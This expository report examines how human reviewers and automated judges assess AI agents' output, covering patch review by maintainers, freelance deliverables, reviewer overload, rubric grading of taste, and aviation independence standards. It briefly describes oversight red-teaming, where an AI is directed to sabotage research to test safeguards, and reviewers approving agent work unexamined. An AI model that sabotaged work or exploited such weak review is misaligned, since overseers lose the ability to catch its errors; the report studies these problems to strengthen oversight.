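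The tests seldom rejected patches that maintainers would have accepted. In a small, nonrandom check of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence against a patch, but passing them did not settle whether maintainers would accept it.

As agents get better at passing tests, more of their remaining faults may be ones only a person would object to. The number of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so models can learn to write better code as well as code that passes tests.

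The maintainers' own decisions were inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged in the past, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore corrected the agents' scores:

corrected acceptance rate = share the maintainers would merge / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 50%. Agents' success rates averaged 24.2 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than by the corrected maintainer decisions. Without the correction, the difference was 34.9 points.

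The correction assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human patches, and that they never accept bad ones. If they accepted some bad patches, the corrected rate overstates how well the agents did. If they recognized some of the old human patches and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the correction should be larger.

The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, which makes them about as strict as the Universal Verifier was on web tasks. But many of these rejections probably concerned details, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to merging on average. METR also tried a looser standard, which accepted any patch more than 80% of the way to merging. The agents' corrected scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so strictness about details does not explain the gap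 between the two.

The study covered only four maintainers and three projects. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing, so a strict reviewer could account for much of the difference. Nothing was at stake in the decisions, and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they would normally use. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The gap may therefore be different for current models and better tests.

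The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults. In ordinary use, a maintainer would send objections back to the agent, and the second version might be good enough to merge.

### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Most commissioned work has no official tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the delivered work. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

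An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so three took about 34 minutes, a small fraction of the time a professional would need to do the work. But the evaluators had training, software that displays dozens of file formats and a good version to compare with, while a client who hires an agent instead of a freelancer has only the agent's version.

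When the index launched in October 2025, human evaluators accepted 2.5% of the projects by the best agent, Manus. They found poor quality in 45.6% of agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A simple program could find many of the corrupted files and short videos, but it would have more trouble detecting childlike drawings or a house that looks different from one picture to the next.

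The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that people recognize acceptable work consistently, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, since 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and they suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

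Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that people accepted 6.3% of the projects by GPT-5.5, 8.3% by Opus 4.8 and 15.8% by Fable 5. The same three models lead the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. Part of the improvement comes from a better setup, which included a larger budget. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the newer ones could spend up to $50, except Fable 5, which had $150.

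The newer agents also had an evaluator, a separate critic agent that opened the files, compared the work with the brief and sent it back until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust, so the critic had probably approved much of the work that people then rejected.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge, which opened both versions in real applications. The researchers tuned it on older models until it accepted about the same share of projects as people did, roughly 3%. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. People therefore accepted at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at most 44% of the Opus 4.8 projects. The judge still ranked the models in nearly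 the same order as people did, so it might help a developer compare agents, but a client could not rely on its verdict about a particular job.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right software could see the problem. The Center for AI Safety thinks the automated judge missed it because the judge, like the agents it evaluates, is bad at operating such software. If so, people's advantage on this kind of work could shrink as AI models get better at using computers.

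An accepted project does not show that an agent could replace the freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and clients often discover what to ask for through those conversations.

### A company that doubled its output

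The maintainers and freelance evaluators had time to look at each piece of work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to reviewers at a software company that used agents to produce much more code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

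Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI tools and continued to grow with use. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI work. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them contained new features and bug fixes instead of routine changes.

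Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without commenting. A reviewer with five hours a week and 20 pull requests can spend 15 minutes on each. If the number doubles, she has seven and a half minutes for each unless she takes time from her own work.

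The company's usual measures of quality did not get worse. Developers undid about the same share of merged changes as before, and the share that needed later fixes also stayed flat. Estimated growth in output was about the same when counting only pull requests that reviewers merged, which suggests that reviewers kept merging about the same share.

A merge shows that someone approved a change, but the approver may not have read it. Reverts are more informative, because they depend on what happens to the code afterwards. But developers can only undo errors that they notice:

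revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of those that developers notice and undo

A 3% revert rate could mean that 6% of changes are faulty and developers undo half of the faulty ones, or that 12% are faulty and developers undo a quarter. The billing repair might not show up in either measure if no customer complained about the small overcharges.

Flat revert and fix rates are still some evidence against a collapse in quality. If reviewers had accepted many changes that visibly broke the product, those rates should have risen. But if the number of changes doubles while the revert rate stays constant, the number of reverts also doubles, and customers are affected by the total number of failures.

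These measures also can't separate the effect of human review from everything else that changed. The models improved during the study, and automated reviewers may have caught errors that people would have caught before. Approval without comment is ambiguous, because a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. The company could measure how many faults reviewers miss by having people carefully re-review a random sample of merged changes.

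The company also supported the use of AI and put no limit on how much its engineers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper bound than an average. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, which produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Reviewers commented far less on code from accounts that run fleets of agents.

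*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. Something similar seems to have happened with ordinary code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Why people approve without examining

When most of an agent's changes are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them without looking is usually right and saves hours of work. She learns that a change was faulty only if someone later traces the problem back to her approval, so she is unlikely to notice that her review catches no errors.

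*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long-term use of AI systems also weakens the abilities a reviewer needs. People who use agents have to approve a stream of requests, follow the agent's plan and judge its results while doing their own work, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias), and to agree with an answer they see before forming their own.

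Some of the evidence for these claims comes from work with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption can be risky, since METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. The study of developers described their habits but didn't measure how many errors those habits caused them to miss.

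Other evidence comes from AI tools that are not agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style or citations as a sign that its answer was accurate. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. Reviewers need these skills, though an experienced maintainer may lose less than someone who is still learning.

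In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which human operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when it fails. Later research found that people who mostly watch a system lose track of what it is doing. The same probably happens to someone who approves an agent's commands as it works. Skill can also fade in people who review finished code, but losing track may be less of a problem for them because they can stop, reread the code and run it, while an operator often has to take over a process that is still running.

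Reviewers also depend on what their software displays. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who sees a short list of code changes after the tests have passed. The reviewer may have no way to tell whether the tests covered the relevant behavior, and the list may leave out the agent's riskiest decisions. A reviewer who then approves a bad change may look careless when the interface did not show the evidence.

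Incentives can also encourage reviewers to accept work. The company in He and colleagues' study measured progress by merged pull requests, so a reviewer who sent work back delayed a colleague's contribution to that total. The study does not show that this changed anyone's decisions, but a company that sets such a target would be wise to track faults found in review too.

### Less to review and better evidence

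The most direct remedy is to limit how much each person reviews. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, a reviewer with ten hours a week can examine 20 changes. When 60 arrive, the company has to let 40 wait, send them through without human review or ask for fewer. A limit forces the company to make that choice openly. Without one, the reviewer might spend only ten minutes on each change. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and giving them enough hands-on work to keep their skills.

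The evidence for these limits is indirect. He and colleagues observed that review load and approval without comment rose together, but other things changed at the same time, and the company did not test a limit. Another company could test one by limiting the number of reviews for some teams and comparing the faults they miss with those missed by teams without a limit.

Jarmak recommends using human review where it can change the outcome. For example, a program can check whether a file opens, while the head of billing can judge whether customers will understand a bill. Her approval of a database change she can't read is unlikely to affect the outcome, so a database engineer should make that decision.

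Companies can also send a person only the work that an automatic check has flagged, but that person never sees the errors the check missed. If the check exposes 61% of errors, as the terminal agents' own checks did, even a perfect reviewer will catch no more than 61%. Also reviewing a random sample of unflagged work would catch some of the rest and show how many errors the check is missing.

Another remedy is to present the work so that the reviewer can easily check whether it is correct. The billing agent could give the head of billing a July bill, the two prices and the number of days on each version, with the new code's total beside them. She could find the error with a calculator in a minute or two. It would be even better to ask her for the expected total before showing her the agent's, because seeing $47.00 first could make her more likely to accept it.

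Reviewers need evidence that lets them test the work. A good explanation alone may only make them more confident. In the TaskVM study, people trusted the clearer display more than the chat window but corrected the same share of errors with both. A file the reviewer can open is more useful. In the bathroom project, a client who received the 3D model along with the picture could discover the fake, if they had the software and knew how to use it.

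### Planting errors to measure detection

A company can measure what its reviewers catch by secretly adding known errors to the work they check. Smyth and colleagues used this method to measure what agents missed in collections of files. It is more informative than counting approvals because the company knows which results should fail.

It also solves a problem with ordinary samples, which contain few errors when most work is good. In an example Jarmak gives for automated graders, 20 of 1,000 finished items are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions would contain only two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

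Suppose the company plants 40 errors over several months, and reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%. They also catch 30 real errors. If real errors are equally hard to find, the company can estimate the total:

estimated real errors = 30 / 0.60 = 50

The reviewers therefore missed about 20 real errors. But with only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 74%, so the reviewers could have missed roughly 11 to 37.

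Obvious planted errors would inflate the estimate, so the company should copy faults that its agents have really made, such as the billing agent's 30-day month. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the code reaches customers. Reviewers should know that the company uses such tests, but not which items contain planted errors. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, and the measured rate would then overstate how much they catch when the tests stop.

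Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, oversight red-teaming, in which an organization directs an AI system to sabotage the organization's research and observes whether its normal safeguards catch the sabotage. The proposal mainly concerns automated safeguards, but an organization could include human reviewers in the same exercise. Chan and colleagues also suggest studying past defects to see how much human and automated review each had received. This method doesn't require planting errors, but it covers only the defects that somebody eventually found.

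### Responsibility without control

Human acceptance can also determine who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person held responsible for a failure despite having little control over the automated system that caused it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organization behind it.

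A reviewer with seven minutes for each large pull request could easily end up in this position. She approved the change, so investigators will find her name on it after a failure. The company may then retrain or replace her without reducing the reviewer's workload. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools for it.

Still, there is a good argument for making someone answer for a decision, since otherwise nobody has much reason to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues, published in 1996, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability only helps if the reviewer is able to check the work, and one who cannot read the code won't find the error however accountable she feels.

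A person who accepts or rejects finished work needs enough time to examine it, the skill to recognize a fault and access to evidence other than the agent's own account. The person also needs the power to stop the work. In what Jarmak calls an advisory review, the work can go ahead even though the reviewer has recorded a rejection. A company can test its own process by having a reviewer reject a harmless change and checking whether the change still reaches customers.

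Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people understand the work they have accepted. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. Different people can cover different parts, as long as someone understands each important one.

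If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, along with any release that depends on it, until it can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing everything, and the prospect of an audit might encourage people to read what they approve. The proposal has no trial results yet. An audit could pass a team that understands the design well but has missed an error in it, so it would not replace testing the work.

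Under the proposal, whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for it, however much of it an AI system did. That is fair if the person could have refused. Before asking the head of billing to accept the repair, the company should give her the July bill, time to check it and the power to keep the old code running. If it can't, someone who has those things should decide instead, and her name should not be on the approval.

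## Design, writing and research that resist a score

The head of billing can find a mistake in a July bill's total with a calculator, but she has no similar test for whether a new website is attractive or a letter to customers has the right tone. Developers can still write criteria for such work and have an evaluator score it. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that this can improve the work a good deal, but that the scores can diverge from the preferences of the person who wrote the criteria.

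### A website graded on taste

Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer behind the game-maker build, paired a generator with an evaluator to design web pages. Without special instructions, Claude usually produced safe layouts that worked but looked unremarkable. Models answer inconsistently when asked whether a page is beautiful, so Rajasekaran wrote four narrower criteria and gave them to both agents.

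| Criterion | What the evaluator looked for | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colors, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates, stock components and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards | Higher |
| Craft | Consistent spacing, harmonious colors, enough contrast and a clear hierarchy of text | Lower |
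| Functionality | Whether visitors can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing | Lower |

Rajasekaran gave design quality and originality more weight because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed score breakdowns, which brought its scores closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and reduced drift from round to round.

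In each round, the evaluator explored the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design or, if the approach wasn't working, switched to a completely different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

One request was for a Dutch art museum's website. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a polished, dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways that visitors used to move between galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen Claude make such a creative leap in a single attempt.

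Scores generally rose over the rounds and then leveled off, and later designs tended to be better. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" also made the designs converge on a particular look, an effect Rajasekaran had not fully anticipated.

A system that delivers only the final version could therefore discard the one its user would have chosen. Rajasekaran doesn't count these cases and was the only human judge, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

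Scoring could fail here for three reasons. First, people may want different things, so no single score suits them all. Second, the criteria may shape the work as well as measure it. Third, people may recognize what they want only when they see it, so nobody could have put it in the criteria beforehand. The first reason can't explain Rajasekaran's preference for middle versions, since the same person wrote the criteria, calibrated the evaluator and judged the results. But it matters as soon as an evaluator works for more than one person.

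### Readers with opposite preferences

Groups of readers can differ in predictable ways when they judge writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers chose between passages by people and passages by AI models. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers preferred the human passages by a factor of six to eight. The general readers leaned the other way on writing quality, choosing the AI passage in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

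An evaluator that matched one group's judgments would often get the other's wrong. Readers also disagreed within each group. On writing quality, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers, so one general reader's choice of passage barely helped predict another's.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that experts in an earlier test of creative writing, from 2024, had the same moderate agreement of 0.41. The three models' scores in that test had almost no correlation with the experts' judgments. Disagreement among experts limits how closely any evaluator can match them, but it can't fully explain a correlation near zero.

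### How closely judge models match readers

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty models wrote the texts, which included fiction, poetry and advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or clear departures from the request, as well as pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining pairs differed mostly in creativity and style.

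Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. The test included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This excluded many of the pairs people would have disagreed about most, which should have made the test easier.

Fourteen language models then chose the better text in each pair. They agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The models differed widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% on the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 48.1%.

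On English scripts, 13 of the 14 models agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and average agreement was about 32%. The percentages imply that there were only 23 script pairs, too few to tell us much about scripts in general. But if the models had been guessing, so many of them would be unlikely to score below half. They probably shared a preference that the annotators did not have, in which case a vote among them would have made the verdicts worse.

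Training a judge on people's choices can help. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained to predict preferences, agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese pairs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit with story preferences from Reddit. The best general-purpose judge agreed with readers 73% of the time, and models trained on 43,827 further comparisons reached 78%. Such models learn the taste of whoever made the comparisons, though, and a company that wants a letter for its own customers is unlikely to have 40,000 examples of what those customers like.

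Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, studied scores instead of choices. They collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them, and an openly available model rated them on the same qualities. The table gives some of the average scores out of five.

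| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge model, human stories | Judge model, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets about equally on all three qualities. The judge model gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its score could not help anyone choose between them.

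Its scores for the human stories varied more but still matched people's ratings poorly. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and, at its highest, 0.31 for elaboration, meaning the amount of detail. The judge's creativity scores followed elaboration more closely than any other quality, whereas people's followed novelty, originality and surprise more closely. An agent that kept revising a story to raise this judge's scores would probably add detail.

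Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, and others may do better. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The judge's agreement with people was slightly lower than human agreement on measures of quality and slightly higher on measures of diversity. A judge can therefore match people on some questions about stories, but before relying on one, a developer has to test it on the question it will be used to answer, against the judgments of the intended readers.

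### Professional work compared side by side

A business report mixes facts with judgments about structure and style. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) assesses such work by having experts compare finished deliverables. The first version of this OpenAI test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation were given the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

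Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The researchers removed labels but left the text unchanged, so the experts may sometimes have recognized an AI model by its style.

Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half an agreement. The researchers also asked other experts to re-judge cases where GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's, and in about 23% of these ratings the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A client could easily disagree with a single expert reviewer.

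OpenAI also built an automatic grader on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A gap of five points below human agreement sounds small, but 71% is not the highest possible score. Suppose one deliverable in each pair is the one most experts would prefer, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p ≈ 0.82

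A perfect grader would therefore agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, which is more often than two experts agree with each other. If the actual grader picks the preferred deliverable with probability q, then:

0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66, so q ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions, the grader picks the wrong deliverable in about 25 of 100 comparisons, and a single expert does so in 18. The calculation ignores ties and treats every pair as equally difficult, but it explains how a model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. By the same calculation, a perfect judge would have agreed with individual experts 70% of the time. But the comparison covered only 10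 pairs of reports, and the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

The GDPval grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it favored work like its own. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by experts.

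### Research that its commissioners rejected

In open-ended research, the hardest thing to judge is often whether the work has answered the question at all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

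The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People had to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts, but the agents did all the engineering.

The original authors then reviewed the results as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They found a few minor results interesting but objected to poorly chosen data, weak reasoning and unclear writing. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

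This was a mistake in reasoning, which an evaluator could find without sharing the authors' taste. The agents sent drafts to a subagent that saw only the paper and a review form, and it found this mistake, objecting that failures with six statistics did not rule out others. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it listed the decisive faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also put too much weight on the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

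The AI reviews identified many of the same problems as the authors, which is a good reason to use them. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers could recognize a good paper or would simply reject everything.

The authors also knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsher than other experts. Conference reviewers often disagree too. Two committees that judged the same submissions to the NeurIPS conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these two papers were far from borderline, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, gave similar results.

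Disagreement between people is a weaker explanation for models' poor scoring in research than in fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 86.1% of the time on the overall usefulness of literature reviews. Two judge models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every measure, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. The models evidently shared a standard that differed from the experts' shared standard and may have favored polished prose over well-supported claims.

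### Work that follows its criteria

The two research papers are also the best evidence that criteria shape the work. When a review challenged the basis of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. One author complained that the resulting paper was "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent made the same complaint in its final self-review. Each caveat probably answered an objection, but together they made the paper worse.

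The effect can be useful. In the web-design experiment, the first version was noticeably better than Claude's usual work before the evaluator had given any feedback, because the criteria were in the generator's instructions. It becomes a problem when a phrase such as "museum quality" makes every design look alike, because the evaluator scores each page separately and may not notice the repetition.

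There is less evidence that people recognize what they want only when they see it. The museum room fits this idea, since Rajasekaran could hardly have asked for a room nobody had imagined. The preference for middle versions also fits, but the evaluator may have scored some designs badly. Detailed rubrics left a similar gap in the Remote Labor Index.

However, people often leave out requirements they could have stated. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length by removing details about the data, approach and format, experts rated GPT-5's work lower. Some surprises at the end of a job therefore come from an incomplete request.

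To test this directly, researchers could have people write down their criteria, then show them several finished designs and count how often they choose one other than the best match. Until someone runs this test, the safest course is to write down every preference the person can state and still let them change their mind.

### What a rubric for taste can establish

Anthropic is more optimistic about scoring subjective work. In its announcement of the outcomes feature, Anthropic says graders can also judge whether text matches a brand's voice or whether a design follows visual guidelines. It cites Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every. Agents draft the text, and a grader scores each draft against Every's editorial principles and the user's voice. Spiral returns only the drafts that pass.

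This is a sensible use of a rubric, because a house style consists largely of rules people have already agreed on. Suppose the company with the billing error writes to customers who paid $47.00 instead of $45.48. Its rubric might require the letter to address the customer by name, state the $1.52 refund in the first two sentences, avoid accounting terms and stay under 120 words. A grader can check each requirement, and a draft that fails probably needs another revision.

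Suppose two drafts pass, one warm and apologetic, the other brisk and a little dry. Both follow the house rules, but the rubric gives the head of billing no reason to prefer either. Adding "the tone should be right" would not help, because vague criteria make the grading noisy, as Anthropic warns in its instructions for the feature.

Those instructions also suggest showing Claude a good example and turning Claude's analysis of it into a rubric. According to Anthropic, this works better than starting from scratch, but the rubric may include features that had little to do with why the example was good. A rubric derived from the ninth version of the museum site, for example, might have required a clear landing page with a menu, and the room with doorways could then have failed.

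The announcement gives no separate results for voice or visual style. Every could measure how well its rubric reflects users' preferences by occasionally including an unmarked rejected draft among those that passed. If users chose the rejected drafts about as often as the others, Every would be enforcing rules that did not matter to them.

### Several candidates and one choice

Even work that depends on taste has parts that a program can check. For example, both of the agents' research papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a script could have caught. For the letter to customers, a program can compare the refund with the billing records and confirm that the links open. A separate evaluator can look for unsupported claims.

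Agents can fix some formatting errors by inspecting their own work. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to turn its GDPval files into images and inspect them, the share of agents that looked at their work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, so many errors remained for a separate check to find. Experts preferred the improved work five percentage points more often.

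After these checks, the person should see several candidates instead of one draft with a score. Suppose 30% of the drafts that pass would really suit the head of billing. With one draft, she has a 30% chance of getting a letter she likes. With four independent drafts, the chance that at least one suits her is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The gain disappears if a judge whose taste is unrelated to hers picks one of the four drafts for her, because she is back to a 30% chance. It also shrinks if the drafts are alike, so the agent should write them from different instructions, such as one that starts with the apology and another that starts with the refund. On a long design job, the system should save every round so the user can return to any earlier version.

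Comparing candidates takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 109 minutes to review a deliverable and 404 to do the task from scratch. At that rate, reviewing four finished deliverables would take 436 minutes, longer than doing the work, although later ones would probably go faster. For large jobs, it makes more sense for the person to compare outlines or sketches and have the agent finish only the chosen one.

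A judge model can shorten the list if it removes only clearly weak candidates. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) supports this limited use. People and judge models largely agreed on which models told the best interactive stories but differed more about the mid-ranked ones. They differed most about the reader's experience, including whether a story felt worth continuing. The person should see the remaining candidates in random order and without their scores, because the scores could sway her.

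The person who commissioned the work should make the final choice. This holds even when little is at stake, although low stakes usually justify less checking. If the head of billing dislikes the tone of a routine letter, the harm is small, but asking her is still the easiest way to learn her preference. She may decide that she doesn't care and let the agent send any draft that passes the checks.

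If she cares more about her customers' taste than her own, the company can send two versions of the letter to small groups of customers and count the complaint calls each one gets. She still has to decide whether fewer calls justify sending a letter she finds dull.

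## Standards and laws that tie the checker's independence to the possible harm

Engineers in aviation and heavy industry, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people, long ago set rules for who may check whose work. Two of their standards require a more independent checker as the possible harm increases. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of AI systems in certain uses.

### Aircraft software and its worst failure

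DO-178C is the main standard companies use to show regulators that aircraft software is fit to fly. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind it in *Explicate ’78*, a report for the US aviation regulator. A separate safety assessment first identifies the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft, which determines the software's level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, a company should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

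Some objectives also need "independence", which means that someone other than the developer of an item has to verify it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some of those on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much busier crew | 62 | 5 |
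| D | Minor: a slight effect, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published counts differ slightly. In the 2013 paper *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway counted 63 objectives at level C. But Holloway and Graydon later identified seven objectives that level B adds to level C, which leaves 62 at level C. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for the last column, three more at each level. The lower figure for level B, 18, fits Holloway and Graydon's analysis, in which 13 verification objectives gain independence at that level and five quality assurance objectives already need it at level C.

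Near the top of the scale, greater danger mostly changes who does the checking. Moving from level B to level A adds two objectives but requires independence for 12 more. Holloway and Graydon treat independence as a reason for confidence in the evidence that the software is correct. A second person's check doesn't change correct code, but it makes any error more likely to have been noticed.

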